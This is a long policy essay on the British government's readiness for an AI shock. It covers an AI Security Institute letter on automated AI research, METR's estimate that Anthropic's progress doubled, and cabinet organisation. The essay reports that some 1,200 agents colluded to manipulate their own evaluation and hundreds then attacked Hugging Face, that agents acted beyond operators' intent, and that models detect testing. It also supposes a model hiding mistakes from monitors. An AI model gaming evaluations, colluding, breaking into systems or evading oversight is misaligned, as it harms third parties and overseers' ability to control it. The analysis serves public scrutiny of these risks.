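# Whether Andy Burnham's government is prepared for an AI shock

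## What Burnham warned of and what an AI shock would be

Andy Burnham became prime minister of the United Kingdom in July 2026. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that artificial intelligence could soon advance faster than people can control it. He proposed four principles for AI developers, a new committee of ministers and an international agreement. On 4 December the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, considered his own government's readiness in a podcast. In *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, the podcast team and Alex Hern of The Economist discussed how a prime minister could prepare for the "next AI shock". An AI shock is a sudden event or rapid change in which AI causes harm or disruption faster than government's ordinary processes can respond.

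### The hearing of 30 November

Burnham gave his warning to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees, the groups of MPs that scrutinise government. The committee regularly questions the prime minister about his work in general. Its *Oral evidence* (2026) from March, for example, contains 107 questions to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer.

In November, Liam Byrne asked Andy Burnham about AI's dangers. Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had reported on AI safety a fortnight earlier. He published the transcript that day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said MPs had worried for some time about AI as a toolkit for cybercriminals and hostile states, but the urgent debate of the past month was about companies that had begun to use AI to improve AI, "without humans in the loop". He asked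 how Burnham would upgrade the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks, and what he would do about systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe.

Burnham replied by reading from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute (2026), or AISI. The institute, which Britain set up in 2023 under Rishi Sunak, is the government body that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and researches its risks. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets some $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

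The first passage he read concerned AI R&D automation, in which AI systems take over some or all of AI research and development. AISI wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up the work. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement. A company's model would do the research that produces a better model, which would do the next round faster, and at some stage people would no longer direct the work or check its steps. AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. The second passage gave AISI's conclusion, also hedged, that on the present course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

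Burnham's words were stronger than the letter's. He said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and, as ABC News reported, that the world was already "at the tipping point" where AI could become seriously harmful. His office was more cautious, writing that the world was "approaching" such a point. Any attempt to hold the government to its warning should probably start from the letter, since that is the advice AISI gave.

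He added that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said that he did not want to alarm anybody, and that AI could bring large gains in health research and productivity. He then turned to his four principles.

### The four guardrails

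The Prime Minister's Office published the written wording the same afternoon in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which refers to the principles as guardrails. They are short, and none specifies how a developer would show that it complies.

The first guardrail, human control, requires that "AI does what we want" and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". A developer would need evidence that its model pursues the goals people gave it, monitoring that catches deviations as they happen, and a way to stop the model even in the middle of a long task. This is the hardest of the four guardrails to meet. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quoted AISI's view that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A developer can promise to try, but on AISI's account it cannot yet show that it will be able to control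 its future models.

The second guardrail is transparency, meaning that "governments and the public are told about the risks" and developers are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". That would oblige a company to share findings it might prefer to keep private, such as the results of its own safety tests, and to report when a model misbehaves. The guardrail sets no deadline for reporting incidents, though the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

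The third guardrail is independent verification, worded in the written version as "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". Burnham also told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a phrase the written version omits. The omission matters in practice because an outsider who receives a finished model for a short test learns much less than one who sits among the staff and reads internal results. Either way, the developer would have to grant access and give up some control over what the checker publishes. Byrne immediately pressed that point, saying that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

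The last guardrail joins two different aims. The first is that "the public can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm", which the text explains as AI "built for science and medicine". It is hard to see how a developer could fail that test, since nearly every AI company can point to some medical use. The second aim, that AI be "kept out of the hands of bad actors", would require developers to know who their customers are, turn some away and protect their models from theft. Taken literally, it is also hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download and run the model. The guardrail's wording does not address that case.

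Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers that he chairs, to unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. That evening the government also published Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, a two-page follow-up to the hearing.

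Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with this. Burnham answered that the proposal had come partly from conversations with them, and that "even they are becoming worried". Two days before the hearing, he had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Their worry is useful to him, but it doesn't mean their companies have agreed to any guardrails.

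### How Burnham's position changed

Little of this was visible in the summer. According to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham took office on 21 July. His stated priorities were the cost of living, more power for the regions and funding social care. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, observed that few of these seemed to involve technology, whereas Starmer had based part of his growth plan on AI.

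Burnham did act on AI that week, though mostly with growth and public services in mind. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet without making him a full cabinet minister. On 24 July he created an AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, and quoted Burnham on "a new industrial revolution". Its only sentence on AISI announced the institute's move into a new department, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

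Even the AI minister's place in the cabinet may not have been Burnham's own idea. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, reported that Burnham had said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI. The evidence is thin, because Khan's source is a post on X. Burnham could also have been reluctant to create the role while taking AI seriously, since the government said it broke up the old department because technology belongs in every department's work. Still, the remark fits the rest of what he did and said in July.

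By September the government was talking about the dangers of AI. On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases. On 22 September Burnham made his first speech to the UN General Assembly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he would use the G20 to pursue a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker. Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejects global AI rules (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). A day later Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the safety and security of the British people was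 the government's "overriding priority" on AI regulation, and that it was keeping all potential interventions under consideration.

The international plan was already two months old when Burnham faced the Liaison Committee in November, but his reason for it was new. In July he had presented AI as a source of growth, and now he said in public that people might lose control of it. Khan called this a major shift in tone, and Burnham told the committee that comment from various quarters had been pointing to "a change in our posture". The government had still made no commitment to new AI laws. Burnham's position may change again. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged from his first four months that his timeline could still change dramatically.

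### Four kinds of AI shock

An event is a shock if it moves faster than the government can respond. A bill usually takes months to pass, budgets come round once a year, and a G20 presidency lasts twelve months. Harm that builds over a decade may be worse in total than harm that arrives in a week, but ministers can deal with it using their normal tools. A government can therefore turn some shocks into ordinary problems by acting faster.

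An AI-assisted cyberattack is the most familiar kind of AI shock. In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, led the government to take some services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. The damage from such an attack often shows within hours or days. Officials can see what has stopped working even when they do not know who is responsible, and much of the remedy involves fixing systems that the government runs.

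A jump in capability that outruns oversight is harder to spot, because nothing may break at first. The agents in Narayan's statement worked for hours or days without further instruction and decided for themselves how to do their tasks. Narayan also cited AISI tests showing that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well above the trend. Even at that rate, the length would grow more than fivefold in the twelve months between Burnham's warning and the summit where he hopes to sign the Compact. AISI told him, in a line that Self quoted, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

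Rapid job losses would be a different kind of shock. Suppose that within a year large employers handed most of their customer service and bookkeeping to AI systems. Every decision could be lawful and every system could work as intended, yet benefit claims would rise faster than retraining schemes or tax revenue could adjust. The DWP, which had just suffered the cyberattack, would have to process those claims.

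The fourth kind is the loss of access to foreign AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose leaders Burnham consulted or planned to consult, are all American or American-owned. An export rule from Washington, a trade dispute or a company's commercial decision could cut off British users at short notice, and any hospital or council that relied on those systems would have to manage without them. The risk grows as the public sector adopts more AI, which is part of the AI Taskforce's job.

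Burnham's warning covered the first two kinds. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office mentions jobs only as something AI can help create, and it does not mention foreign access. This is defensible, because the statement was about AI safety and a prime minister who lists every danger may get action on none of them. But the guardrails would not help a clerk who loses their job to AI. The fourth guardrail might even make the loss of access more likely, because if developers must keep their models from bad actors, they or their home government will have to decide who counts as one.

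### How to tell whether a government is prepared

Preparing for shocks like these involves judging the threat, organising ministers and officials, protecting public systems, getting reliable information from AI companies, deciding on legislation, and seeking agreement abroad. The same four questions apply to each of these jobs, and the announcements of 30 November already show why each question is needed.

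A useful answer to the question of who is responsible names an office with authority over the others involved. Ball found it unclear how much of the government's scattered AI work the AI minister would oversee day to day after the July reorganisation.

On 30 November Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent, a request they can decline, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Budget provided £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million. The sum covers the testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so it is unclear from the total whether any one of these has enough.

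The government has promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. It gave no date for its review of every department's cyber defences, which it described only as "rapid".

The criteria for failure are best set beforehand, since almost any outcome can be presented as progress afterwards. The Manchester Compact will have failed if the summit ends without signatures, and arguably also if leaders sign a text that requires nothing definite of developers. The transparency guardrail will have failed if ministers learn of a serious incident from a newspaper. On 2 December, Barker reported, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. This is reasonable advice for a household, but it leaves part of the preparation to citizens. It also provides another test, because people without a second account would be the first to notice if the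 rest of the preparation had failed.

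## Judging how serious the threat is

The warning to Burnham came in a four-page letter dated 29 November from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI). They drew on AISI's own tests and on figures from AI companies, which AISI has no legal power to demand. Those figures measure different things, and press summaries have sometimes confused them, so a minister checking the argument needs to know what each one measures.

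### The four steps of the letter

AI companies hand a growing share of their research to AI. The argument starts from this fact, which is its least disputed part. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that goes through the letter's figures, OpenAI reports that each of its researchers now directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

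De Zoete and Burnikell then argue that this delegation makes AI improve faster. They cite an estimate by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

Their third step is that oversight may weaken in the meantime, partly because there is so much work to check. According to ai-monitor, Anthropic has about 30,000 agents running at once on its internal platform. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic released in September, says that an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. That may be enough if the system reliably puts the worst cases at the top, but then the people depend on its ranking.

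Companies use their most capable models internally for months, to build the next generation, before government testers or the public have access. AISI also found that models often recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

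A July incident shows what weak oversight can look like. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, although they had no authorised way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

The last step is the conclusion Burnham read to MPs, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. AISI cautions that nobody knows how far automation will go and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive late.

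The conclusion requires only that AI capabilities improve faster than the methods for controlling them, not full recursive self-improvement. AI can certainly help with safety research, and if it doubled the pace of both, the balance between them might stay roughly the same. The argument therefore depends more on the third step than on the second, although the second has received most of the attention. The third step is also the least measured, because researchers have rough indices of how capable a model is but nothing comparable for how well people can control it.

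### How the feedback loop works and what could slow it

AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November describes the mechanism behind the second step. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better models can take on more of this work. AISI added that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next. A flaw in one model could, in principle, pass to its successor without anyone putting it there.

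AISI did not predict how far the loop will go, and wrote that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. The easiest reason to quantify is that people still do some of the work.

Suppose one round of research takes ten working days. Someone spends nine days writing code, running experiments and analysing the output, and a senior researcher spends the tenth deciding whether the result is sound and what to try next. If AI does the first nine days' work ten times faster, that work takes 0.9 days. The researcher still needs a full day, so the round takes 1.9 days and research moves about 5.3 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, the round would take one day, so research could move at most ten times faster. If the researcher needed two of the original ten days, the limit would be five times.

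Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people still do the work that took a share h of the original time, and AI does the rest s times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s). This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

If the company also lets AI make the researcher's decision, at the same tenfold speed, the round takes one day instead of 1.9. Research then runs at ten times the old pace instead of 5.3, without any improvement in the AI. A company in a race has a reason to remove the day the researcher spends deciding, because it is probably the largest remaining source of delay, but that is also when a person would notice that something had gone wrong.

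Computing power could be another bottleneck, because experiments need it and having more ideas does not by itself let a company run more of them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to a runaway loop, but argues that there is a good chance AI could keep accelerating without extra hardware. A shortage of training data might also slow the loop, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported in July.

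These limits explain why a huge gain in researchers' productivity can bring only a modest gain in progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) started from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled and worked out how much faster its methods would have to improve. She works at METR but took no part in that assessment. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the old rate of progress and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since the average of three and one is two. Cotra allowed a range of two to three times for this speed-up.

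Developing better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter about equally, so with computing power fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate at which methods improve then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The figure is very uncertain, as she said herself, but Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

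Others have used quite different conversions. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that a fivefold speed-up in labour would double progress. Anthropic's position at the time implied that doubling progress would take a speed-up of something like fortyfold. If staff really are working twelve times faster, progress should have more than doubled on Redwood's conversion and fallen well short of doubling on Anthropic's. The practical lesson for a minister is to ask whether a figure refers to staff productivity or to the pace of progress, because "our researchers are ten times more productive" and "our models are improving twice as fast" could both be true of the same company in the same month.

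### What the companies' figures measure

The letter's most widely quoted figure is that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This matches the figure for August that Anthropic announced in September, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered the announcement at the time.

To produce it, the company took about 15,000 research tasks from its July work logs, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. It used Claude to investigate how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, then used a separate Claude model to rate each kind from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). At level four, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No work reached level five, but more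 than 90% was at or above the level where AI collaborates with people.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and only a large error in the rating could account for it. But Claude rated Claude's contribution, and nobody outside Anthropic has publicly repeated the exercise. The index also describes how people and AI divide the work, but doesn't measure whether that work produces better models sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measurements, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates computing power.

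OpenAI's figure is closer to a success rate. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, the company's agents solve almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. The figure appears to cover tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, presumably ones they thought an agent might manage. Even among those, slightly more than half needed a person or failed.

Neither figure measures how fast AI is improving. The main evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October. They examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They also compared how fast Anthropic's score had risen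 in different periods on an internal version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, used that wording in a letter to Liam Byrne and said the company broadly agreed. Press coverage is less precise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, and ai-monitor attributed the whole doubling to AI's work on AI. METR attributed most of the acceleration to that work, with substantial uncertainty. It tentatively put the share at about 80% for the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

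The doubling is also uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration, while the high end would mean Anthropic making almost three years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR's researchers were, however, confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

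A reader cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that the redactions Byrne raised at the hearing covered a majority of the evidence its team found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A minister therefore has the opinion of competent outsiders who saw a good deal of the material, which is useful, but less so than evidence that other experts could test.

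The lower estimate of 1.4 is the strongest evidence in METR's work against the letter's second step. If AI had sped up research as much at other companies as at Anthropic, adding their models should have made less difference. The comparison may be unfair to those companies, though, because METR was examining Anthropic's unreleased models and may have had only released models from the others.

ai-monitor names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies where AI has become much more than an assistant, but gives figures only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

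These figures are good evidence for the letter's first step at Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence for the second step is good but partly hidden at Anthropic, and weaker elsewhere.

### Whether the warning was right, late or overstated

Most researchers who have taken a public position on the seriousness of the threat did so before AISI wrote to Burnham, in response to METR or to Anthropic's figures. Their arguments still apply to AISI's letter, because its claims are largely the same.

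Cotra would probably find it too mild. She called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years because acceleration can compound. If today's models double the pace of research, better ones may double it again, and she argued that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI plausibly caused the change. Anthropic had said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra compared the threshold with METR's findings and thought the company had already met it.

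METR itself was more measured about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings don't conflict, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

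The complaint that the warning came late has considerable support. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's result had not surprised him, but that he was surprised by how many people it did surprise. He argued that people inside the companies had been saying loudly for some time that the situation was grim. Even specialists had guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

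Ministers had earlier signals too. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the American think tank IFP. In August, after interviews with 25 AI researchers, Field wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that researchers at the leading companies worried about automating their own jobs more than any other. AISI had itself made part of the case in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, which said that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerged earlier, while companies were still developing a model.

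So an attentive official could have told Burnham almost everything in the letter in mid-October. The main addition was METR's estimate, which had been published 24 days before AISI wrote. That delay is not slow for a government, but if the estimate is right, AI now progresses as much in 24 days as it used to in 48.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has made the most developed case that such warnings overstate the evidence. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of automation levels, he argued that people were skipping several steps: handing a task to AI is different from automating it, automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and none of this guarantees faster progress, let alone recursive self-improvement.

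His main example is software. A year ago many people expected output to increase enormously once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point. They ship somewhat faster, he wrote, but the benefit to users is unclear and they still need engineers. He expects the same at AI companies, where AI will do any work that can be specified as a task and people will do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He also suspects that researchers who all use the same few models will come to have similar ideas.

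METR's estimate partly answers Narayanan. METR found a change in how fast the models improved, which is the outcome he says automation need not affect. But the index relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, and his argument is mainly about work without them. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), similarly argued that the loop may stop after one round if an AI cannot tell whether what it has developed is any good. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," Yang said. Schmidhuber, another scientist in the same article, expected future models to get past such barriers.

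Narayanan is closer to AISI than his tone suggests. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that they could lose control if the loop closed fully. But he expects the bottleneck to stay, while AISI worries that it will go. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether companies will keep people in the process when doing so slows them down, which depends only partly on the technology. Competitive pressure is evidence against his expectation, and so is the outcry over the companies' direction. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

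Anthropic's account falls between these positions. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic has commercial reasons to make its models sound powerful, so its agreement with METR is weaker evidence than a sceptic's would be.

AISI's warning seems right as a statement about what could happen. AISI did not present it as a forecast, and it would be overstated as one. Burnham's remark that the world was already "at the tipping point" is harder to defend, because none of the published figures shows such a point.

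### What should change a minister's mind

The most informative new evidence would be an assessment like METR's at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using the same index and baseline. If the pace of progress had doubled there too, a minister could no longer treat Anthropic as an exception. If outside inspectors found that both companies had kept to their old pace, the letter's second step would look much weaker. Released models are a poor substitute for this kind of assessment. Mowshowitz conceded that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, and that only the unreleased ones ruled this out.

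Somebody in government could also read what Anthropic redacted. Byrne (2026) asked the company on 4 December to share the full report in confidence by 11 December. The redacted evidence might strengthen the case, as METR's confidence suggests, or it might be consistent with the innocent explanations that METR mentioned.

The top level of Anthropic's automation index, level five, will be worth watching because no person supervises the work there. A rise from 26% to 50% of work at level four would continue a known trend, but any substantial share at level five would be a different kind of change. A minister should also take notice if the share of AI-led work keeps climbing for another six months while the models improve no faster than before. Narayanan's sceptical argument predicts this, and it would be hard to explain if Cotra were right.

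Evidence on oversight should count for at least as much, but there is less of it. A company could plant known violations among its agents' transcripts and report how many its monitors catch. If outsiders confirmed that the catch rate was high and stable, that would be a good reason to worry less, even if progress kept accelerating. Another attack that the victim discovered before the developer did, as happened in July, would be a reason for more concern.

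Some of this evidence may never be clear enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on an expert workshop the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025, warned that the most extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. AISI's remark about late evidence raises the same concern.

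Waiting also leaves the government further behind than it used to. Suppose a minister waits a year for more data, and a bill then takes another year to pass. At the old pace, AI would have made two years' worth of progress by the time the law took effect. At METR's central estimate it would have made four years' worth, and at 1.4 times the old pace nearly three.

That is a reason to require stronger evidence for measures that would do more harm if they proved mistaken. Paying for better measurement, or asking companies for comparable figures, would cost little and be easy to reverse, and the present evidence is surely enough to justify it. Stopping a company from training a model would be expensive, and a minister could reasonably want the doubling confirmed at a second company first. Anthropic has at least specified the rate of progress at which it would treat the situation as changed under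 its own policy, whereas Burnham's four guardrails contain no such number.

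## Organising the government to respond

Burnham can reorganise his own government almost alone, whereas he needs Parliament to pass a law and other governments to sign a compact. He decides which ministers deal with AI, what each is responsible for and which of them have to meet. These choices matter most in a shock, when ministers have little time to argue about who is responsible.

### What a prime minister controls

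Within a week of taking office, Burnham had used several of these powers to break up one department, enlarge two others and set up a new Office for the PM and Cabinet, without having to wait for a vote. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that most of his changes to departments were to take practical effect on the day he announced them.

The prime minister also picks ministers and can dismiss them, although the King formally approves their appointment. According to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), Burnham made John Healey chancellor, gave Jonathan Reynolds the enlarged business department, and put Louise Haigh in charge of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government.

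His control over money is less direct. The Treasury negotiates spending with each department and usually settles it at a Budget or a spending review. A prime minister has no large fund of his own to spend on an emergency. He can overrule the chancellor, but that would do him some political damage.

Legal powers are also spread across government, because Acts of Parliament usually give them to secretaries of state, the ministers who run departments. If Burnham wanted to change the rules for a benefit, for example, he would need the work and pensions secretary to do it. Most responses to an AI shock would therefore need several ministers to agree, and cabinet committees exist to get that agreement.

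### The AI Cabinet Committee

A cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government. The Institute for Government's guide *Cabinet committees* explains that prime ministers create and abolish these committees at will and choose their members and remits. Some committees meet in person, but many work by letter, with one minister making a proposal and the others writing back to agree or object.

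The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham will chair the new AI committee and described its broad purpose, but disclosed very little else. The announcement named no other members and gave no date for a first meeting.

The government normally publishes a little more than that. The *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership*, last updated on 11 May under Keir Starmer, gives each committee's members and a sentence or so on its task. For instance, the prime minister and the chancellor jointly chaired the Growth and Living Standards Committee, which was to consider growth and living standards. A similar entry for the AI committee would reveal little about its work, but it would show whether the Treasury and the DWP have seats.

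Starmer's government published its first committee list three months after the election. Burnham has been in office for more than four months. The delay proves little by itself, since the Institute for Government found that lists often lag behind changes, and that none appeared between November 2020 and October 2021 despite reports of new committees. But until the committee is listed, nobody outside government can tell who is on it.

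The committee could settle disputes between parts of government that cannot overrule each other. Suppose AISI discovered that a widely used model had begun to hide its mistakes from its monitoring software, while the DWP was using that model to sort benefit claims. AISI might want every department to stop using the model at once, and the DWP might reply that stopping would delay payments to people with no other income. Both could be right. The committee could hear the two sides and choose, and both would have to comply. If the chancellor were a member, ministers could settle in the same meeting who would pay for the extra staff to process claims by hand.

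The committee has authority only within government, so it could not make the developer repair its model or give ministers powers that Parliament had not granted.

Many government committees achieve little. Former ministers interviewed by the Institute mostly had a low opinion of them. Jim Knight and Lynne Featherstone, from different parties, each called them a "waste of time". David Hanson said that "really the decisions were being made somewhere else". Healey, now the chancellor, recalled that very few of the committees he knew took decisions that had not essentially been prepared in advance. The AI committee will need his agreement whenever it wants to spend money.

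Healey's complaint is perhaps less damning than it sounds. A committee of busy ministers can't work out in an hour whether a model is safe, so it is better for officials to narrow the choice beforehand. But if the meeting only confirms what two departments have privately agreed, a third department with a good objection hears about it too late.

Another likely cause is that the same few ministers sit on most of the committees. In May, Starmer's government had ten committees and two sub-committees. Darren Jones sat on eleven of the twelve, and Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, sat on ten. A minister on that many committees will probably read the papers for the ones the prime minister cares about and send a deputy's comments to the rest.

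Burnham's decision to chair the committee should help with attendance. It is a weaker sign of commitment than it may appear, though, because Starmer chaired all seven committees he sat on. A better sign would be how often the committee meets after media attention fades. Starmer set up a Future of Work Committee after he entered government in 2024 and disbanded it in November 2025.

Burnham also needs to say what happens to the existing committees. Starmer left a Digital and Technology Committee, which could claim responsibility for many of the same issues, and a National Security Council that deals with hostile states. If all three discuss AI, a minister who loses an argument in one can reopen it in another.

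### Who is in charge of AI

When Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he split its work three ways. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows that AI strategy, public bodies' adoption of AI and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service, which builds and modernises online public services, went to the culture department along with telecoms and online safety. Science went to Reynolds's business department.

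Several people lead the AI work at the centre of government. Narayan, the AI minister, leads the AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office, it reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce is in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which Romeo runs and for which Haigh is the senior minister.

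The Cabinet Office cited the Covid Vaccines Taskforce as the model for the AI Taskforce, praising it as an empowered unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The comparison is only partly convincing. The Vaccines Taskforce had one main job, to obtain working vaccines, and anyone could see whether it had succeeded. The AI Taskforce has to raise growth, improve public services and direct the whole AI strategy, and more than one person could plausibly claim or refuse responsibility for each.

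The committee could make this simpler, because its ministers can settle disputes that the Taskforce's officials can only report. Narayan's junior rank in cabinet need not keep him off it, since the Institute found several ministers of similar rank on Starmer's committee. He might gain more from it than anyone else because he has no department of his own, so a decision that binds Reynolds or Healey is more useful to him than another meeting with them.

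In early December the Institute for Government published a podcast with Alex Hern and a comment piece, *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, on what Burnham's government can do, but the public descriptions of the two don't include the answers. The Institute's staff had already assessed the July changes and reached different conclusions.

Hannah White, the Institute's chief executive, welcomed the new office around the prime minister, and Markson quoted her as calling it "long overdue". The Institute's commission had recommended such an office in 2024. White was discussing the prime minister's ability to pursue his priorities in general.

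Her colleague Heloise Dunlop looked at AI in particular and thought Burnham had made a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argued that the old department could consider AI together with other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's digital plans. The AI minister's responsibilities are now split between the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's new office, and neither contains the Government Digital Service. Dunlop added that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that if Burnham thought the old department was too weak, he should have backed it.

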